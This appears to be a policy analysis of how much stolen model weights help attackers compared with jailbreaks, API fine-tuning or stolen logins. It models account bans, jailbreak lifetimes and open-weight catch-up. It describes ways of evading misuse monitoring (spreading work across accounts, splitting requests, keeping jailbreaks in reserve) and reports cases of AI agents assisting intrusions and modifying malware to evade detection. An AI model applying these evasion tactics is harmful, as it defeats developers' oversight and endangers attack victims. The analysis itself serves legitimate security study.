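Safeguards that still work after a thief has the weights may be hard to build. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tested safeguards on three small open-weight models, including one whose developers had built safety into its earliest training and one with a safeguard meant to ruin the model if anyone fine-tuned it for harm. The study found that safeguards designed to withstand harmful fine-tuning still failed against cheaper methods that involve no training. A thief can choose whichever method works, so a defence that stops only fine-tuning does little good. The models have between 1 and 9 billion weights, and the same defences might hold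 up better or worse in a frontier model.

A thief can therefore probably remove most refusals from a stolen model. This only gives them abilities the model already had, which a perfect jailbreak would also unlock. Weights offer something different in kind only if further training can make the model more capable.

### What further training added to gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker who had skilled engineers, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever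 behaviour scored well.

OpenAI's researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, while its scores on tests such as graduate-level science held up. The loss of performance that other researchers saw when they removed refusals from smaller models is therefore avoidable, at least for people with OpenAI's methods and staff.

For biology, they then trained the model to use a web browser while working through specialist problems, including laboratory procedures that they had inserted mistakes into. For hacking, they gave it a computer terminal and 264 puzzles like those used in security competitions, where players must break into a system to find a hidden string of text.

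The study's main benchmark was o3, one of OpenAI's best closed models at the time. The biology tests used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to represent the most someone could get from o3 by jailbreaking it. They therefore compared an altered open-weight model with an ideal jailbreak of a stronger closed one, which is close to the comparison sceptics ask for.

| Test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models |
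|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge for making biological threats | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Lower | Clearly higher, as was the unaltered gpt-oss |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
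| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both failed every one without hints | Not compared |

The biology training raised scores substantially, but Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the model no longer refusing and making better use of the browser. A jailbreak also overcomes refusals, and customers can get models that browse the web. The altered model still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had created training data to address that weakness.

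The hacking training raised scores on the professional puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not raise its scores. It failed mainly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising ideas too early, and practice on more puzzles didn't fix these general faults. None of the other methods the researchers tried added more than four percentage points.

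An attacker could make up for a weak model by letting it try many times. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. That many attempts may be practical when searching a program's source code on the attacker's own computer, but would be risky against a live system whose owner might notice.

OpenAI wanted to publish the model, so it had an interest in finding little danger. But it didn't give rival open-weight models the same extra training, which probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over them. On the other hand, the researchers acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's limit, because their datasets were small and their tools simple. They also didn't retrain it on the biological material that OpenAI had removed or reduced in the original training data. They had some reason to expect little from this,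 since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data hadn't been filtered in the same way.

### A thief starts from a higher level

A sceptic can read the study as evidence that customisation failed. A team with OpenAI's expertise, acting as an attacker would, gave an open-weight model expensive extra training, and the result was on average no better than a closed model without refusals. On this reading, an attacker would have done better to look for a good jailbreak of o3.

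This is a fair conclusion about gpt-oss, which started behind the frontier. A stolen frontier model starts level with it. Suppose that ability is a single number and that a jailbreak costs nothing in performance. Then the advantage over a jailbroken frontier model is:

altered open-weight model: starting ability + gain from training − frontier ability

altered stolen model: gain from training

If the frontier model scores 100, the open-weight model scores 85, and training adds 10 points to either, the trained open-weight model reaches 95. That is still 5 points below the jailbroken frontier model, so the training is wasted. Training a stolen copy of the frontier model raises its score to 110, a new level of capability that no customer can match.

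The answer then depends on the size of the gain, and the gpt-oss results still support the sceptics. The gain in hacking was close to zero, and most of the gain in biology was available by other means. The hacking result didn't surprise Wallace and colleagues, because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to carry out long tasks. Developers train their frontier models heavily in the same skills, so spending another million dollars on training a stolen frontier model might add even less.

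A thief might have better data than OpenAI, however. OpenAI's training set contained no real examples of zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. An intelligence agency may have a collection of these, and a state weapons laboratory may have years of unpublished results. Either could train a stolen model on its records in private, while a customer would have to send them to an AI company. No jailbreak makes this kind of private training possible, though nobody outside such agencies knows how much it would help.

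A small gain also matters more in a model that is already close to a dangerous threshold. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk in both biology and hacking, so a model that only matched o3 was not an obvious emergency. Anthropic was much less sure that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, was not yet capable enough to replace scarce weapons specialists. A few points of improvement might push such a model past that threshold.

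The best evidence that customisation can cause serious harm comes from image models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Making these images is a narrow task, and users can see at once whether the result is what they wanted. Users can't check their results as quickly when developing a new pathogen or carrying out a long network intrusion, and there is no comparable record of people fine-tuning language models to a new level of skill in either.

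### Fine-tuning through an API

In early 2025, the fine-tuning that some developers sell through their APIs was a serious weakness. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) used it on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Before fine-tuning, the models refused nearly every harmful request, and none scored above 6% on a measure of how specific and convincing their harmful answers were. Afterwards, they rarely refused, and all scored above 80%.

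Customers could therefore get one of the main benefits of holding weights, the lasting removal of refusals, without stealing anything. High scores didn't always mean useful answers, though. One altered version of an open-weight DeepSeek model scored over 93%, but the researchers read its output and found that it had stopped reasoning and its answers were much worse.

Those results are out of date. The researchers wrote that a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped their attack, and that developers barely seemed to be trying to defend these services. Such filters have since become standard for frontier models. They can also catch harmful output from a fine-tuned model, because the model still runs on the developer's computers. But Murphy and colleagues warned that no known defence could guarantee safety against more sophisticated attacks of this kind. Nobody appears to have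 published a comparable test on the best models of 2026.

The fine-tuning service is also a limited substitute for weights because the developer decides which models to offer, while a thief can alter whichever model they have stolen. The three models in the study were the strongest that each company let customers fine-tune, and one of them, Claude 3 Haiku, was the smallest in its family.

### Abilities behind a safeguard and models behind a wall

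Companies hold back dangerous abilities in two ways, and a jailbreak can defeat only one of them, the use of safeguards. Fable 5 and the public version of Astra run on the same models as their restricted counterparts, so only safeguards keep customers from using the dangerous abilities.

Anthropic says it gave Fable 5 the strongest safeguards it had ever applied to a model, and knew of no universal jailbreak on June 30, the day before it restored access. It also thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos 5 wrote working exploits ten times as often as Opus 4.8, the model that takes over when Fable 5's classifiers block a request. An attacker with a very good jailbreak of Fable 5 should do nearly as well as one using Mythos 5, so s, the share of a stolen copy's value that the best alternative provides, would be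 near 1 for this task. If the attacker had no such jailbreak and nothing better than Opus 4.8, s would be about 0.1.

Other models have no public service. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to chosen partners, such as Apple, Amazon and Cisco. A jailbreaker outside those companies could not prompt it, so the best alternative was a different model. The next best at the time on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network was Opus 4.6, which completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, against 22 for Mythos Preview. By that measure s was about 0.73. But Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three attempts out of ten and Opus 4.6 never did, so s was zero for an attacker who needed complete control.

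Developers also keep versions of their models that outsiders aren't meant to use. OpenAI published the original gpt-oss weights but kept the dangerous altered copy private, along with the version of o3 that doesn't refuse. Companies need such models to find out how much harm a determined attacker could do, but a thief who stole one would also benefit from the developer's work on it. If a company altered a frontier model the way OpenAI altered gpt-oss, the test copy might be more useful to an attacker than the product.

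A thief doesn't automatically get all of this. Someone who copies the weights behind a public service gets only that model, and would have to find and copy an unreleased successor separately. The table also includes a login belonging to one of the developer's partners, which is another way to reach a restricted model.

| What the attacker wants | Jailbreak of a public service | A partner's login | Stolen weights |
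|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities that a public model's safeguards block | Yes, if the jailbreak is good enough | Yes, if the partner's version allows them | Yes, after removing any refusals |
| A model that only partners can use | No | Yes, until the developer closes the account | Yes, if the thief takes that model |
| A test version kept inside the company | No | No, unless the company has shared it | Yes, if the thief takes that version |
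| Training on secret data | Only by sending the data to the developer | Only by sending the data to the developer | Yes, in private |

### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

A handful of members of a private online forum, all outside Anthropic's programme, gained access to Mythos Preview on the day the company announced it and used it regularly afterwards. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported this on April 21, citing documents and a person familiar with the matter. Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

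One member of the group that gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model worked for an Anthropic contractor and had valid login details, so the group needed neither a jailbreak nor a copy of the weights. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group used information from a data leak at Mercor, an AI start-up. The group reportedly used the model for harmless tasks, not cyberattacks.

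Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. The statement does not make clear whether the company's monitoring had noticed the group before the press did.

Sceptics can use this case to repair their third premise. Outsiders can't jailbreak a restricted model they have no access to, but getting a login may be far easier than getting the weights, which the developer guards closely. Every partner and contractor who receives access adds another login that someone could steal, buy or share. An attacker who wants to use the best hacking model for a few days may therefore not need its weights.

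The model stays with the developer when someone has only a login, so that person can't retrain it on secret data or remove its refusals, and has to jailbreak whatever safeguards the partner's version retains. The forum members were doing harmless things, which misuse monitoring is unlikely to flag, so their weeks of access are weak evidence that someone planning an attack on a power grid could have kept the account for as long.

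## Does running a model privately allow larger and better hidden misuse?

When an attacker jailbreaks a hosted model, the developer still has a record of the requests and can act on it later, but it has no record of what someone does with a private copy. The secrecy helps most in long projects, and in biology, where few other people would notice the work. The advantage is smaller than it seems, because determined customers have kept large operations going for weeks by spreading them over many accounts.

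### What a developer can do after a jailbreak works

Besides reviewing and banning an account, the developer can connect it to others, tell the authorities and warn the intended victims. It can't do any of this when someone runs a private copy. In one case from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company traced an account's logins to relay servers that a banned group of accounts had also used.

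A developer can detect a dangerous user and still not prevent the harm. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and the company banned it after human review. OpenAI later told a Canadian minister in a letter that it had not alerted the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". The following February, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She had a second account, which the company discovered only after police named her, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* reports that OpenAI has since promised to refer similar cases to the police and to get better at detecting people who return after a ban.

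Whether or not ChatGPT helped her, OpenAI had a chance to alert someone eight months before the shooting. It would not have had that chance if she had used a private model.

### How long an account lasts

Suppose each harmful request has a chance p of leading to a ban. The chance that an account survives n requests is:

survival = (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.1%, the account has a 90% chance of surviving 100 requests but only a 0.7% chance of surviving 5,000. For 300 requests, which is within OpenAI's estimate for a cyber operation, the chance is 74%. Monitoring this good would usually stop a very long project but rarely someone with a few questions.

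The 0.1% figure is invented, and developers don't appear to publish the real one. The formula also assumes that the attacker has one account and that every request carries the same risk, whatever happened to the others. The table shows the chance of finishing the work under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Work that takes 100 requests | Work that takes 5,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| One account, 0.1% risk per request | 90% | 0.7% |
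| One account each; half of attackers face no risk and the other half face 0.2% | 91% | 50% |
| Ten accounts, used one after another | Almost 100% | 97% |
| Unlimited accounts, but half of all bans expose the rest | 95% | 8% |
| One account; each request split into three parts, with 0.01% risk per part | 97% | 22% |

Differences in detection risk between jailbreaks matter a great deal, even though the average risk stays at 0.1%. If monitoring can't detect some jailbreaks at all, attackers who use them can continue indefinitely.

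An attacker sending 5,000 requests would expect to lose about five accounts, so ten are usually enough. Extra accounts help much less if the developer can link them to each other. Splitting a request into innocent-looking parts helps only if it reduces the risk per request by a larger factor than it increases the number of requests. An attacker who cuts the risk per request to a fifth but has to send five times as many requests gains nothing.

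Buying access from a reseller has much the same effect as having spare accounts. When the developer bans the reseller's account, the reseller moves its customers to another one.

These chances also affect s, the share of a stolen copy's value that the best alternative provides. Suppose a jailbreak lowers the model's performance by 2%, and a 300-request project is worthless unless the attacker finishes it. With one account, the jailbreak provides about 0.98 × 74%, or 73%, of the value of a private copy at full performance. That rises to about 98% with ten accounts that the developer can't link.

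### Large operations through an API

Attackers already use these methods. Criminals who Anthropic suspects belong to the extortion group ShinyHunters used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack more organisations. An Iranian spyware developer spread the work across free accounts in 16 single-person organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less well when the developer split the work into smaller tasks.

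Customers can also operate on a large scale if each request looks ordinary. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Its instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary role-play app. If each message had a 0.1% risk of a ban, the studio would have expected more than 2,300 bans.

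Anthropic also accuses Alibaba of training its own models on Claude's answers. On the busiest day, Anthropic counted nearly 3 million exchanges from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba switched to another. The accusation comes from a competitor, but Anthropic could measure the volume of traffic directly.

The sceptics are therefore largely right about scale. A private copy has no account limits, but its holder needs more hardware for every extra copy running at once, and API customers can already send millions of requests. An API mainly limits the scale of suspicious requests, because each one gives the developer another chance to notice the misuse. Most of the private copy's advantage in scale comes from the developer being unable to see its requests.

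### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Its operators got past Claude's refusals by lying about who they were and what the work was for.

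Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, at times carrying out several operations per second. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting the contents of a database, while the human operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results.

Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them, and it notified affected organisations and the authorities. The bans took Claude away from the attackers, which presumably protected some organisations they had not yet broken into. But the bans couldn't recover stolen data, and there were signs that the group had already given other teams access to some networks.

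It is hard to say how much harm the detection prevented. Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders can't tell how long it went unnoticed. Some of the attacks might have failed anyway, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work. A private copy of the model would have had the same fault.

The case shows that a state-sponsored group could break into valuable targets through an ordinary commercial service, as the sceptics would expect. The aftermath is harder to reconcile with their view, because the group lost its accounts and some victims learned of the attack from the company whose model the group was using. If the group had run a private copy, the victims would have had to notice the intrusions themselves.

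The risk of exposure has not deterred other state hackers. Anthropic's 2026 disclosures describe a group, apparently tied to Russian state espionage, that used Claude in operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology agency in North Africa. When security software detected the group's malware, its AI agents modified the malware until the software no longer detected it.

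### Biological research through Claude

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists used Claude in ways that could help someone develop biological weapons. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and much of the work could also lead to vaccines or medicines.

| Research | What the classifiers did | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus spread better and evade immunity | Blocked the request that started the investigation | Later, editing of research documents |
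| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Kept the researcher on two weak models | Mostly clerical help with planning and data |
| Immune evasion in the group of viruses that includes smallpox | Let the request through | A full grant application in about an hour |
| Cataloguing venom toxins and optimising them | Let most of the work through, by design | Help building the catalogue and the software |
| Redesigning toxins for a national programme | Let most of the work through, by design | Research help and progress reports |

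The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The work was to take place at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform concealed their messages by using a service that doesn't retain customers' data. When Claude was likely to refuse a question, the platform could send it to another company's model.

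Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator returned within days. The platform's customers still reached Claude through services that kept no data, and the chikungunya research continued.

The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. At a 0.1% risk per message, an account would have about a 5% chance of surviving 3,000 messages, so the real risk for requests like these was probably much lower. The classifiers limited the help this person got more than the eventual discovery did, because they blocked such work on Anthropic's better models. A thief with the weights of one of those models could have used its full ability.

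Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases for breaking its regional rules. A researcher in a permitted country might have done the same work without losing the account.

These cases are good evidence for the sceptics that scientists can get useful help through an API, even after a ban. But the monitoring also produced information that governments might not otherwise have had. A company under cyberattack may notice the intruder, whereas an AI developer may be the only outsider who sees a biological project in its early stages. That makes secrecy more valuable in biology than in hacking, unless the project attracts attention in other ways, such as through its purchases.

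Anthropic concluded that classifiers can't reliably judge a scientist's intentions and that only vetted users should have access to the most advanced biological abilities. Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, also called for this restriction in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026). If developers adopt it, fewer people will be able to try jailbreaking models with those abilities, and a stolen copy will give an attacker more that they can't get elsewhere.

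### Misuse that nobody detects

Developers can disclose only the misuse they find. Undetected misuse through an API is uncounted, so no one can calculate what share developers catch.

Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic would have missed another 832 such accounts if it caught half of them, and about 7,500 if it caught a tenth. The higher catch rate would make monitoring a serious threat to attackers, while the lower one would support the sceptics' view that attackers are nearly as safe using an API as a private copy.

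Only one of the misuse cases that Anthropic described in September 2026 involved its Fable or Mythos models, and that case involved copying a model's abilities. These models' stronger safeguards may have kept attackers away, or the people who misuse the best models may be better at hiding it.

Some attackers combine the two kinds of access. A researcher whom Anthropic links to Chinese military institutions used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences, and connected the software to a model running on an internal network. Anthropic could observe the researcher's work with Claude, but not with the other model. The researcher's use of Claude suggests that the private model wasn't a complete substitute, perhaps because it was less capable. If so, a stolen copy of Claude would have removed that reason to use the API.

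### Private models and terrorists

Adam Hadley, the head of Tech Against Terrorism, argued in July 2026 that a model stripped of its safeguards and run on private hardware is close to an ideal technology for terrorists. They need no account, no company keeps logs of what they ask, and no provider can cut them off.

Hadley was answering Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), who argued in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* that AI makes some terrorist work more efficient but has not been shown to transform it. Terrorists have tended to prefer cheap, reliable tools that are easy to adapt. The Provisional IRA, for instance, used a timer designed to remind motorists when their parking would expire. Hadley accepted nearly all of this reasoning but thought it supported the opposite conclusion, because a stripped model is also cheap, reliable and easy to adapt.

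Other sceptical work also expects gradual change. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that terrorists will rely mostly on commercial and open tools, and that the effects will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Broekaret and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, find that AI only moderately worsens the more likely scenarios, although small gains can compound. Hadley also expects small amounts of help and encouragement to add up for someone radicalising alone, so he disagrees with the sceptics partly about how much those small gains matter.

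The answer also depends on whether fear of surveillance holds terrorists back. Glazzard and colleagues suggest this fear may be one reason terrorists have made limited use of AI. If so, private models could lead to more misuse. But they also say public chatbots are often undetectable and safe for terrorists to use, or at least seem so. People who already feel safe on a public service have little reason to set up their own model.

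Hadley's argument applies much better to open-weight models than to stolen ones. Anyone can download a small stripped model and run it cheaply, but few terrorists could steal a frontier model. He concedes that an individual could not run a model with 2.8 trillion weights at home. He worries that someone with enough hardware might offer a stripped frontier model as a service from a country that tolerates it. Users would have to trust that operator not to keep their messages or hand them to the police.

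## How long do a jailbreak and a stolen copy stay useful?

A developer can patch a jailbreak but can't take back stolen weights. The thief's advantage is smaller than it seems, because an attacker who loses one jailbreak can look for another, and the stolen model falls behind newer ones within months. A stolen copy stays useful longest in biology, where advice that would help someone make a weapon today would still help in ten years.

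### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior US officials that his researchers had used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks from Fable 5. Fears of unauthorised Chinese access reportedly also influenced what the government did next (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

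On Friday, June 12, the government banned foreign nationals from using either model. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that the order came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and that Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argued in calls with officials that Amazon had found only a narrow bypass. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

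Anthropic then trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the suspension.

### What the repair achieved

Anyone misusing Fable 5 through Anthropic's servers lost access on June 12, but someone with a stolen copy could have kept using it, and the new classifier would not have affected them. The thief would also have had an advantage over Anthropic's partners, who couldn't use Mythos 5 for defence during the two weeks that the company was changing its safeguards.

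Anthropic says the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, although the company had already given Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any earlier model. A developer can't keep making such repairs indefinitely if each one causes more harmless requests to be flagged. The 99% figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, so it is weak evidence about what a determined person could do with a different one.

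Sceptics can also argue from this episode that stealing Fable 5 would have added nothing for this task, because weaker models did the same work in Anthropic's tests. One of them, Kimi K2.7, comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its main models, and nobody can withdraw a published model. Closing the gap in Fable 5 therefore took little away from attackers.

That makes the episode a poor test of a serious jailbreak. Nobody knows how long Anthropic would need to fix one that unlocked the full hacking ability of Mythos 5, or what an attacker would do in the meantime. Anthropic also learned of this technique because researchers reported it, which a criminal would not have done. The company has since invited outsiders to submit cyber jailbreaks and promised to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. Those measures should shorten the life of reported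 jailbreaks, but unreported ones last until the developer's own monitoring finds them.

### One jailbreak after another

A jailbreak doesn't have to last if the attacker can soon replace it. Let L be the number of days that a typical jailbreak works and S the number of days it takes to find the next one. The attacker then has access for this share of the time:

availability = L ÷ (L + S)

If a jailbreak lasts 14 days and the next takes 2 days to find, the attacker has access 88% of the time, and a project that needs ten days of access would take 11 to 12 days. If a jailbreak lasts 3 days and the next takes 60 days to find, the attacker has access 5% of the time, and the same project would take about seven months.

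The formula assumes that the attacker starts searching only when the old jailbreak fails. Someone who always searches ahead could have almost unbroken access in the first case. In the second, a well-funded group could run many searches at once. If n searches run in parallel and succeed at random times, the share of time with at least one working jailbreak is:

availability = 1 − e^(−nL/S)

With 20 searches, the group would find a jailbreak every three days on average and have access about 63% of the time. It might do better by saving some jailbreaks for later, since a developer can't learn from attacks that nobody has used. It would do worse if one fix blocked several related jailbreaks.

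Search times vary widely, since a quick random search is enough for some leading models but not for the best defended. There is less evidence on lifetimes. The Fable 5 bypass worked for at most three days in public, but a government order ended it, which is unusual. Most of the 28 jailbreaks in Anthropic's study no longer got past its classifiers but a few still did, so lifetimes seem to differ a lot, though the study didn't measure them. Without typical values for L, we can't tell which of the two examples is closer to an attacker's real position.

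Interruptions also hurt some projects more than others. A biologist can wait a month between questions, but defenders may find an intruder inside a company's network while the intruder looks for a new jailbreak.

Even after a jailbreak stops working, an attacker keeps the answers it produced. Someone who needs a dozen answers can save them in an afternoon, so a later fix won't stop them. The permanence of stolen weights therefore matters most to people who need a model's help repeatedly.

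### Why nobody can recall a copy

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes publishing a dangerous model's weights as a persistent and irreversible risk. A theft is slightly more reversible at first, because if only one group has the file, the police or an intelligence agency could in principle seize it. They would have to learn of the theft, find every copy and establish that the group hadn't shared any. This gets harder each month, and nobody could ever be certain that no copies remained.

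If a developer retires a model after a year and replaces it with something safer, a thief could keep using the stolen copy. The developer therefore needs to protect old weights for as long as they could give someone an advantage.

### How quickly other models catch up

A stolen copy stays as capable as it was on the day of the theft, unless the thief trains it further. Other models, including some that anyone can download, keep improving. The earlier estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months now looks too high for general ability.

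In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag of open-weight models at four months in May 2026. The best of them were 8 points behind on Epoch's index, which combines many tests. Epoch compares that difference to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its previous estimate of the lag was three months, so the gap isn't steadily closing.

In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

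*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used another general index and counted the days between the release of an open-weight model and that of the first public closed model to reach the same score. The gap varied widely from model to model.

| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
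| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, possibly because developers tune their models to well-known tests. But private testers often use open-weight models through outside companies, which may serve degraded versions and make the gap look larger than it is.

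The lag sets a limit on how long a thief stays ahead of people who download models for free:

months of lead = lag − months between the model's release and the thief's first use of it

Suppose a thief copies a model one month after release and needs another month to get it running. The thief then has a lead of two months if the lag is four months, or five months if the lag is seven. Stealing the model two months before its release would add three months to either lead. Raschka notes that companies may reach a given score privately before they release anything, so a thief who takes an unreleased model could have a much longer lead.

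Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on November 4, scored higher than Fable 5 on the index Raschka chose. Someone who stole Fable 5 on its release day would have had at most 148 days with a better general model than anyone could download.

By December 3, customers could use a newer model, Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on the same index, compared with 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. An attacker with a good jailbreak of Fable 5.2 would then have had a better general assistant than someone with a copy of Fable 5 from June. In the sceptics' formula, s would have risen above 1, making the marginal risk of the old copy negative.

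### What Kimi K3 couldn't do

A short lag can still leave a large difference in ability. In July 2026, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were released. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared it with the US models that were best at hacking.

One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model gets credit for each stage it reaches in turning a flaw into an exploit. The last and most serious stage is running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The other test, "The Last Ones", is AISI's simulated company network. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the US models' average score on ExploitBench.

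| | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws for which the model ran its own code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed in "The Last Ones" | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The testers switched off the US models' external safeguards, so the results are close to what a thief would get. Kimi K3, the free alternative, has its own safeguards, but they didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. A stolen copy would be much more useful for exploits, because the US models reached the stage that gives an attacker control for about half the flaws, while Kimi K3 never reached it.

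Yet Kimi K3 wasn't very far behind in time. It averaged 17 steps, slightly more than the 16 averaged by Opus 4.6, which was only about five months older. The gap in ability was large because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made an unusually big advance in April. A lag of a few months can therefore be a much bigger disadvantage just after a breakthrough than when progress is slow. AISI warned that its estimate didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the April advance.

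Kimi K3 also finished the simulated network once in ten attempts. Three months earlier, Mythos Preview was the only model, open or closed, that had finished it. A single success could be largely due to chance, and the two institutes called their assessment preliminary. But the result means a thief's advantage against small, weakly defended networks was already shrinking.

Open-weight models could match a stolen copy in general ability but remain behind it in hacking if their developers choose to limit that ability. Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions. Nobody had independently verified those figures, and the restricted model still beat its predecessor.

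### Old hacking skills and old biology

Hacking targets improve over time, as models do. Once a software maker fixes a flaw, an exploit for it works only on machines whose owners haven't installed the update. Defenders can also use a newer model to look for flaws and fix them before attackers find them with an older one. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare, because they can use the best closed models before attackers get anything similar without safeguards. Stealing a new model removes that time, so the first weeks after a theft are probably the most dangerous.

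A test from late 2026 shows how quickly a model can become outdated for hacking. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong protections and no route deliberately left open for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research part of the network in every completed run, at a median cost of $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model that July, failed every time. A thief who had stolen it that summer would have been unable to use it to break into a network that newer models could.

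The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and part of Windows' protection, no people were defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. A customer would also need a jailbreak to get this performance from the public versions. Even so, companies that prepare for models like these should become much harder for last year's models to attack.

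An old copy of a stolen model would still be useful for attacking neglected systems. Some organisations install updates months late, and others rely on old software that nobody maintains. A criminal who can choose among thousands of victims might therefore use the same stolen model for years, with gradually worse results.

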